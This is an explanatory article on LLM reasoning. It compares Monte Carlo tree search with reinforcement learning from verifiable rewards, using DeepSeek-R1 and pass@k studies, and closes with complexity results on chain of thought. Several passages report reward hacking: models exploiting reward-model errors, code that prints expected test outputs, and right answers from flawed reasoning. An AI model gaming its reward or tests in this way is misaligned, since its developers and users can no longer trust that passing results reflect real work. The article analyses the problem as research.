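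DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and ran into three problems. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, using a trained model to provide the reward leads to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek instead trained R1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable final answers rather than individual steps.

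DeepSeek gives no scores for the failed runs and warns that the failures do not mean these methods cannot produce good reasoning models. The negative finding is also narrower than often assumed. The team could not get the self-improving loop to work, but DeepSeek writes that MCTS can improve answers when a pre-trained value model guides it, and that process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers or assisting a search. rStar-Math ran a self-improving loop for four rounds, but on mathematics problems where it could check steps by executing code.

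### Why visit counts work badly for text

Eric Jang, the roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, attributes part of the trouble to the selection rule. In his interview with Dwarkesh, he argues that a language model will most likely never sample the same child node twice. For example, if a model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.7, it will produce that exact sentence about once in 1,250 samples.

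Suppose every child is new, so that its visit count $N(s,a)$ is 0, and the search has no evidence to separate them, so that all have the same average value $Q$. Then AlphaGo's selection rule reduces to

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+0} \right] = \arg\max_a P(s,a)$$

since $Q$, $c$ and $\sqrt{N(s)}$ are the same for every child. The search picks whatever the model already considered most likely. In the Go example, the unlikely move B overtook A only after repeated visits to both, which cannot happen if every child is new.

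Developers can get round this by keeping the list of moves fixed. Ugadiarov and colleagues sample a fixed number of candidate sentences when the search first expands a node, then rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The search can then visit the same candidates repeatedly, which makes its visit counts meaningful. However, it will never find a good step that was not among the first few samples. It also runs out of visits quickly. A tree with 4 candidates at each node and 16 levels has about 4.3 billion possible endings, while 10,000 tokens are enough for only 200 steps of 50 tokens each. Most nodes that the search reaches will therefore have one visit or none.

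Jang's point concerns exact repetition, but continuations with different wording often repeat the same meaning. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran a beam search with 20 continuations per node on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They converted the continuations into vectors that represent their meaning and compared those from the same node. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. A search can therefore use its compute on twenty wordings of one idea and record each as a new move. In Go, all twenty visits would count towards the same move and make its average value more reliable.

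Huang and colleagues use this redundancy to save computation by expanding fewer branches where the candidates are similar. On MATH-500, MCTS with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using the model's own confidence as the score, solved 88.0% of problems with about 134,000 tokens. With pruning, it solved 89.0% with 14,000 tokens, so about nine tenths of the original tree was evidently unnecessary.

Pruning risks discarding useful branches. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested a method that merges similar branches and permanently discards the alternatives below them. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, it ran out of branches to explore on nearly every problem. Its accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 28.4% for an MCTS method that kept the alternatives. Branches with similar wording can contain different ideas, and a small model's vectors seem to blur the difference.

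Even a search that recognised duplicates perfectly would have to estimate the value of an unfinished argument. In a proof, ten correct steps may lead nowhere, and an odd-looking substitution may prove necessary. Jang suspects that AlphaGo's rule would be too greedy here and favour "obvious thoughts that are correct" but do not solve the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS for complex reasoning only if the reward model is at least 90% accurate. Even meeting this demanding condition does not guarantee success, since a search that chooses the right branch 90% of the time and never backtracks will make ten correct choices in a row only about 35% of the time.

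Jang expects researchers to revisit forward search and says it might return in a form different from AlphaGo's. One candidate is *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS inside reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the tree helps find solutions for the model to learn from. Its nodes are blocks of 256 tokens, in trees of up to about 64 levels. Longer blocks made the tree too narrow to find correct solutions reliably, and shorter ones required too much time to reprocess the text above each node. Go has no such trade-off because its rules define what a move is.

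### Trees against other uses of the same tokens

A tree search generates far more text than a single answer, so outperforming one proves little. The natural comparison is with best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete solutions independently and an evaluator picks one. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) states the expected result, that tree search can get more out of its samples when the signal at each step is informative. Ugadiarov and colleagues report figures consistent with this. They used the same fine-tuned Llama 2 and the same value network for both methods, with similar but unequal token budgets. Their own search, ReSCALE, replaces AlphaZero's selection rule.

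| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game24 tokens | Game24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero-style, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| AlphaZero-style, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

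On Game24, the medium-sized tree beat best-of-32 by 30 percentage points with a comparable amount of compute. On GSM8K, the small tree led by less than 3 points but used fewer tokens. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A wrong first step in Game24 often makes the puzzle impossible, and the three remaining numbers are enough to determine this. School word problems like those in GSM8K involve fewer real choices, and reconsidering them helps less.

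The large AlphaZero-style tree did worse on GSM8K than the small one, despite using many times more tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the failures and found that the search kept returning to a few actions and then chose the most visited one, ignoring possibly better alternatives. In AlphaGo, choosing by visit count protected against flukes. ReSCALE divides the visits more evenly at the root. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four two simulations each, and the last two four each. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the search budget, without any change to the language model. This is encouraging for tree search, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a result at 58% on GSM8K may not carry over to models that solve nearly all of it.

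Even with stronger models, a more elaborate search does not always solve more problems. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with beam search and a process reward model solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems using about 36,000 tokens. MCTS with the same kind of guidance solved 16.0% using 66,000 tokens. With the model's own confidence as the score, MCTS beat beam search on MATH-500, 88.0% to 86.7%, but used 13 times as many tokens.

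Small token budgets cause a different problem, because a search may use all its tokens comparing the beginnings of solutions before it finishes one. When Mahila and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 3,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500, the MCTS method reached a complete answer, right or wrong, on only 26.0% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, it did so on 68.8%. Independent sampling mostly avoids this problem, since each sample is a complete attempt.

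None of these experiments compares tree search with one long chain of thought from the same model using the same number of tokens, though that comparison would matter most for choosing a method. The closest evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* concerns plain sampling. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers, which uses about 11,400 tokens, barely improved its result.

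DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on each other, whereas a long chain of thought can return to an earlier step and correct it. That is plausible, but R1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. A tree search over GPT-4o's steps might have done better than voting, but it would still have needed an evaluator. R1 needs nothing outside the model to produce its answer, which is a large practical advantage for developers.

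### Where a tree helps

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the finished result or an evaluator can accurately tell good candidates from bad ones. Mathematics with numerical answers and programming with test suites meet this condition, and formal proof meets it even better. According to their survey, reported gains from MCTS methods in these fields are routinely 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This is a weak baseline because it gets only one attempt. For tasks that involve looking up documents and reasoning from them, the survey calls the evaluation fragile because only part of the result can be checked.

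Agents that operate websites are an intermediate case. *ExACT* (2024) compared agents with and without search on web tasks grouped by the number of steps a person would need. MCTS raised the success rate from 42.4% to 47.8% on tasks of one to three steps, from 20.9% to 32.5% on tasks of four to nine steps, and from 11.6% to 16.5% on longer tasks. The proportional gain was larger on tasks of four or more steps, where there are more chances to make a mistake, though an agent without search might also have improved with several attempts. These results are old and the agents were weak by current standards, so they are better evidence of where search helps than of how well agents perform now.

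Jang similarly distinguishes mathematics, where one can back up and see which paths look good, from a business negotiation, which is less like a tree. A negotiator who has made an offer cannot take it back and try another branch from the same position. A program could explore the branches in advance, but it would have to predict how the other side will respond, and a language model's predictions of that are much less reliable than the rules of Go.

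## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model?

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, language models trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *RL for LLMs*, a lecture by OpenAI's Noam Brown, o1 worked on a problem for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no search tree. The model writes complete answers, a program checks them, and an optimisation procedure makes the successful ones more likely. R1 is the best example of how this training works because DeepSeek published its algorithm, its rewards and many of its settings.

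### Comparing answers within a group

For each question, the training program samples a group of answers from the current model and gives each a reward $r$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

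Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. One right answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87. If 15 are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.26 and the wrong answer has −3.87.

The program then changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in parameters that raises the log-probability fastest. Pretraining uses the same inner sum on existing text. Here the model has written the text itself, and the sign of $A_i$ determines whether its tokens become more or less likely. DeepSeek's full method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises the model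 for drifting away from a recent copy of itself.

PPO, an older algorithm, trains a separate value model to estimate the advantage, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. DeepSeek found a value model hard to train for its tree search, and GRPO does not need one.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first tested how far reinforcement learning could go by itself. It trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A program rewarded final answers that matched known solutions and code that passed test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

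*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suggest that if longer answers are right more often, they have higher advantages on average, so training makes long answers more likely along with right ones. The growth also depended on the maximum length. When DeepSeek doubled it to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

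R1-Zero increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives. An intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." partway through solving an equation and started over. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment".

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

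### One result for thousands of tokens

The update gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a right answer contains a useless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. Training can correct this only over many answers, and only if such detours appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. AlphaGo Zero had less of this problem because its search produced an improved target for every move.

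In his interview with Dwarkesh, Eric Jang gives the example of two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happened to play a single good move it would not normally play. A program that imitates the winner of each game gets one useful example and learns nothing new from the other 99 games. Jang says this can still work with millions of games, but the signal is very noisy.

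Dwarkesh also argues that an untrained model gets far less information from each guess in reinforcement learning than from each word in ordinary training. Suppose the text so far is "The sky is", the right next word is "blue", and the model gives "blue" a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000. In ordinary training, the model receives the right word, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, or 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model guesses a word and receives only a right-or-wrong signal. That signal carries at most one bit on average, and far less when the guess is almost certainly wrong.

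| Chance of being right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a yes-or-no result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Pretraining moves a language model out of the top row before reinforcement learning starts, but there is still only one right-or-wrong result for the whole answer. If an 8,000-token answer has a 25% chance of being right, learning whether it is right yields 0.81 bits. Training on 8,000 tokens of existing text yields 8,000 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. By this measure, the accuracy reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, over R1-Zero's whole training.

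The small amount of information in RLVR's feedback explains why it needs so many samples, but not whether it creates new abilities, such as new mathematics, or only helps a model select from what it already knows. AlphaGo Zero received only one win or loss per game, about 29 million bits in all, and became far stronger than any human player. It computed the rest of its training signal from the rules. The number of bits also measures how unexpected feedback is, not how useful it is. Many of the bits in ordinary text concern names and choices between synonyms, which are less useful than a checker's single bit on whether a solution works.

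### Counting attempts

To settle that question, researchers compare the trained model with its base model over many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A benchmark's pass@1 or pass@256 score is the average over its problems.

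Researchers do not know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include at least one right answer, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. For example, if one of four answers is right, pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from practically 100% to 50%.

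Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. For mathematics, they compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

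The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model could also solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues then measured the probabilities that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers and found them as high as those for its own more typical answers. They ran this test on only two problems, so it adds little to the broader comparison.

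They conclude that RLVR mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. The table below gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
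| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain at one attempt is much larger than the loss at 256 attempts. Most of the loss on the test problems came after step 150, when the model was improving quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test problems. With 128 problems per step, it had gone through the training set almost 29 times by the end of training, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero. Repeating the same problems so often may have caused much of the decline.

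The base model did not always overtake the trained ones. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six resulting models still scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at $k = 256$. These differences are too small to support either side, but they do not fit the claim that base models score higher on every benchmark once $k$ is large enough.

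The team also tested the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and it clearly beat its base model at every $k$. In this comparison, training on a stronger model's text with the ordinary next-token objective extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the size of the space of possible texts. Unlike a Go program, a language model that started by producing random text would almost never earn a reward, so it needs pretraining. But pretraining also keeps the model close to the kinds of solution it has already learned, because an unusual attempt will usually fail, and reinforcement learning then makes it even less likely.

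### Longer training

R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, while the Qwen model in the table learned from about 460,000. Short runs may therefore show only the first effect of reinforcement learning, which is to make the model's existing solutions more reliable. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training can uncover strategies that the base model does not find even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, however, *ProRL* also acknowledges a drop in pass@k, so longer training did not simply reverse the earlier finding. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, later presented a follow-up, BroRL, as a way past performance plateaus.

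Progress during training can also be sudden. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which uses families of coding problems that isolate particular strategies, reports that language models can grok during reinforcement learning, meaning they suddenly generalise after a long period of training. A comparison made before such a jump would miss the improvement.

Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which stayed ahead of its base model up to $k = 1,024$ and kept a lasting lead on a benchmark of recent coding problems. This conflicts with the coding results of Yue and colleagues, though the two teams used different models and training data.

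### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large $k$, the benchmark's answer format starts to matter. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model can do better by ruling out implausible numbers, even if it can't solve the problem.

Wen and colleagues therefore count a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up by the usual measure, which checks only the answer, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended.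 On MATH-500 the difference was small because the base model solved most problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern held on the 18 that were left. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K. On the filtered AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, not counting an ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in coding, where a guess will almost never pass every test.

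But checking solutions by hand is difficult. In one AIME solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so one could still argue that the model can solve the problem, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

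The automated judge also has weaknesses. It learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model and might be more likely to accept the long, orderly answers that RLVR produces. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and found the same lead when they required all its verdicts to be positive. Their results show convincingly that pass@k overstates what base models can do in mathematics, but they do not explain the coding results, in which guessing plays almost no part.

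Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 20% of the model's answers use correct reasoning. The mean reward is then 0.26, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The proof assumes that correct reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning and that the group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones, so it does not apply to a problem that the model always gets wrong.

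### Problems the base model almost never solves

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one right answer only about 15% of the time. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, that falls to 1.6%. Groups with no right answer provide no signal, so a model trained with RLVR learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities the most. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a formal version of this point, which is that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer.

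Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether a little help from a teacher could overcome this. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They chose 20 problems near that limit, 10 that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 it had not solved at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO to a wider selection of problems, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

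Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base models, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. This supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary RLVR, but it also shows that training with only about 60 worked examples can raise the limit. Since the new method adds both a teacher and a changing selection of problems, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

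In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found gains without a teacher. They invented four algebraic systems that a model could not have memorised. In one, each element is a group of three letters. Combining two elements means adding the letters' positions, counting A as 0 and starting again from A after Z, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. They trained six small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

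The trained models reliably solved 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues count a problem as reliably solved if the model succeeds at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on the solved problems was 60%. They explain that a moderate improvement at each step can greatly improve success on the whole problem, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a chain of five steps about 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it completes the chain 17% of the time.

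Whether this is a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. By Wang and colleagues' calculation, a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, and even a rate of 1% gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256). Some of the problems they class as beyond the base model might therefore count as solvable in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. With a 0.24% chance per attempt, a base model would have about a 92% chance of solving the chain of five at least once in 1,024 attempts.

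For longer chains, the disagreement stops mattering in practice. On the map with twenty junctions, where random choices succeed once in 95 trillion attempts, reinforcement learning on complete routes would almost never produce a reward. On maps with a single junction of five roads, a group of eight attempts would include a correct one 83% of the time. If training on those small maps raised the success rate per junction to 90%, and the skill carried over to the large map, the driver would find the whole route 12% of the time. The driver could have made each correct choice before training, but would not have combined all twenty in any realistic number of attempts.

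Skills do not always carry over, however. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training tasks through RLVR but may fall back on a brittle alternative in a different domain. Wang and colleagues also found that training can damage existing skills. Their Llama and Gemma models improved a great deal on operations they had been bad at but became worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models lost much less of their existing skill.

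*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often requires a base model that already covers the desired answers well. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose base models sometimes got the single operations right and could learn from those successes. Most likely, RLVR makes existing steps more reliable, which can let the model solve new problems if training includes easier problems that it sometimes solves.

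### Changes inside the model

Other researchers look for new abilities in the network's internal activity instead of its answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features (recurring patterns of activity) throughout training and scores their connection with reasoning. Many of the features that RLVR strengthened already existed in the base model. Another 13 scored near zero early in training and clearly above zero at the end. The paper interprets these as new reasoning behaviours that RLVR created.

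That interpretation goes further than the measurement, because a feature can start to play a part in reasoning without being new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about arithmetic, finding that RLVR changes the final probabilities of the model's outputs but does not reshape its internal representations of errors in reasoning. The two results are compatible, since the model could acquire some new features and still represent arithmetic errors as before. Neither study measures how many additional problems the model can solve.

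### Earning a score

RLVR trains a model to raise a score instead of to match existing text. Pretraining loss is lowest only when the model gives each token its true probability, whereas in RLVR any output that passes the check earns the full reward. A program that prints the expected results of the test cases would score as well as one that solves the problem, so training may reinforce this shortcut if the model can find out what the tests contain. Go does not have this weakness because winning under the rules is the whole aim of the game.

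DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward R1's reasoning, but it had no such rules for the helpfulness or safety of ordinary conversation. To reward those qualities, it trained reward models on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 labelled responses. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

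Even an exact check of the final answer does not check the reasoning behind it. Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and had their judge examine the reasoning as well as the answers. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. They warn that training may strengthen a mistaken habit that happens to produce right answers. The reward could include the judge's verdict, but the judge is itself a trained model, so this could lead to reward hacking again.

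## Is a reasoning model still a next-token predictor, and does it search?

People who say that a language model "only predicts the next token" may mean that it writes one token at a time, that its developers trained it only to match existing text, or that it can't do more computation than fits in one prediction step. Bachmann and Nagarajan criticize the debate for confusing how a model writes with how it learned. What a model can compute is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

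Reasoning models still write one token at a time. DeepSeek-R1 generates text the same way as its base model, so when it writes "Wait" and starts over, the abandoned attempt stays in the text. Its training is no longer only next-token prediction, because DeepSeek also rewarded it for correct answers. What it can compute depends on how much it writes before it answers.

### Answering at once

A transformer passes its vectors through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can update all positions in a layer in parallel, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of dependent operations, however long the question is.

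As Merrill and Sabharwal explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), earlier work had proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit for longer inputs may have many more gates side by side, but the number of layers stays fixed.

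Such a circuit can check whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s by adding up all the digits at once. Tracking five cups as someone keeps rearranging them is harder, because the final order depends on every rearrangement in sequence. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for shuffles of every length. They believe the same about checking whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets.

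The limit appears only as inputs grow. A large model might follow 20 rearrangements within its layers, but if the theorists are right, every such model fails once the sequence is long enough.

### Writing before answering

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate tokens remove this limit. They had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine did, so the text serves as the memory that the network lacks. To find out what the current cell contains, the transformer uses attention to look up the token that recorded the last change to that cell.

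They summarise the result as

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input and $t(n)$ is the number of intermediate tokens. $\mathsf{TIME}$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about the given number of steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left side means that $t$ tokens are enough for the transformer to imitate $t$ steps of the machine. The right side means that a machine can imitate the transformer in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps. The squares appear because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

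| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more, and probably not the one-way streets |
| Proportional to $n$ | Among others, everything a finite-state machine can, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It includes finding a route on a map and solving systems of linear equations. It probably does not include finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, so even a chain of thought of this length would probably not solve every instance of that problem.

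Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. To show what a transformer can do, they also idealise attention, so that each head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects. They slightly change the masking and normalisation for the same purpose. Their upper limits on what a transformer can do hold without these changes to the architecture.

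Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that a transformer with $T$ intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, if the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also trained transformers to combine permutations, repeatedly square numbers and evaluate circuits. The transformers needed very many layers or failed altogether without a chain of thought, but a few layers were enough with one.

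Even a modest increase in length makes more problems solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that some problems can be solved with about $n^{1.01}$ intermediate tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $n$. If a small increase never helped, they argue, padding the inputs and repeating the argument would show that a large increase doesn't help either, which would contradict a classical theorem about Turing machines.

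These results weaken a common objection to next-token prediction, because the additional computing power comes from the loop that emits one token and feeds it back in. But the theorems establish only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

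### When training hides the plan

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's map of five roads, suitable parameters exist but training doesn't find them. Their name for the lookup that the models learned is the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its coach's involuntary cues. To confirm that the models relied on this lookup, they gave the trained models a randomly chosen first village. In nearly all settings, the models followed the road through that village to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the destination.

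Once a model has learned the lookup, only predicting the first village can still train it to plan. To predict that village correctly, the model has to trace the road back from the destination through several operations, and a single wrong one makes the answer no better than a guess. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five steps right doesn't lower the loss. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models to write the route backwards, so that each village followed from the one before, even small models trained from scratch learned the task.

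Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but found that it was partly caused by how the map was presented. Bachmann and Nagarajan had listed the road segments in random order and put the destination after them. When Frydenlund kept each road's segments together and put the question before the map, all 11 training runs succeeded with two, three, four or five roads, using ordinary next-token training. Moving the question did not help when the segments were shuffled. The network can evidently learn to choose a road, but has great trouble reassembling one from shuffled segments at the same time.

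In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) later measured how far ahead a network can plan before it writes anything. They kept the shuffled maps but asked only for the first village, and they trained each model on maps with roads of one length. Their criterion for planning was generous, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance with at least one number of roads.

| Model and method | Greatest depth, in steps |
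|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |
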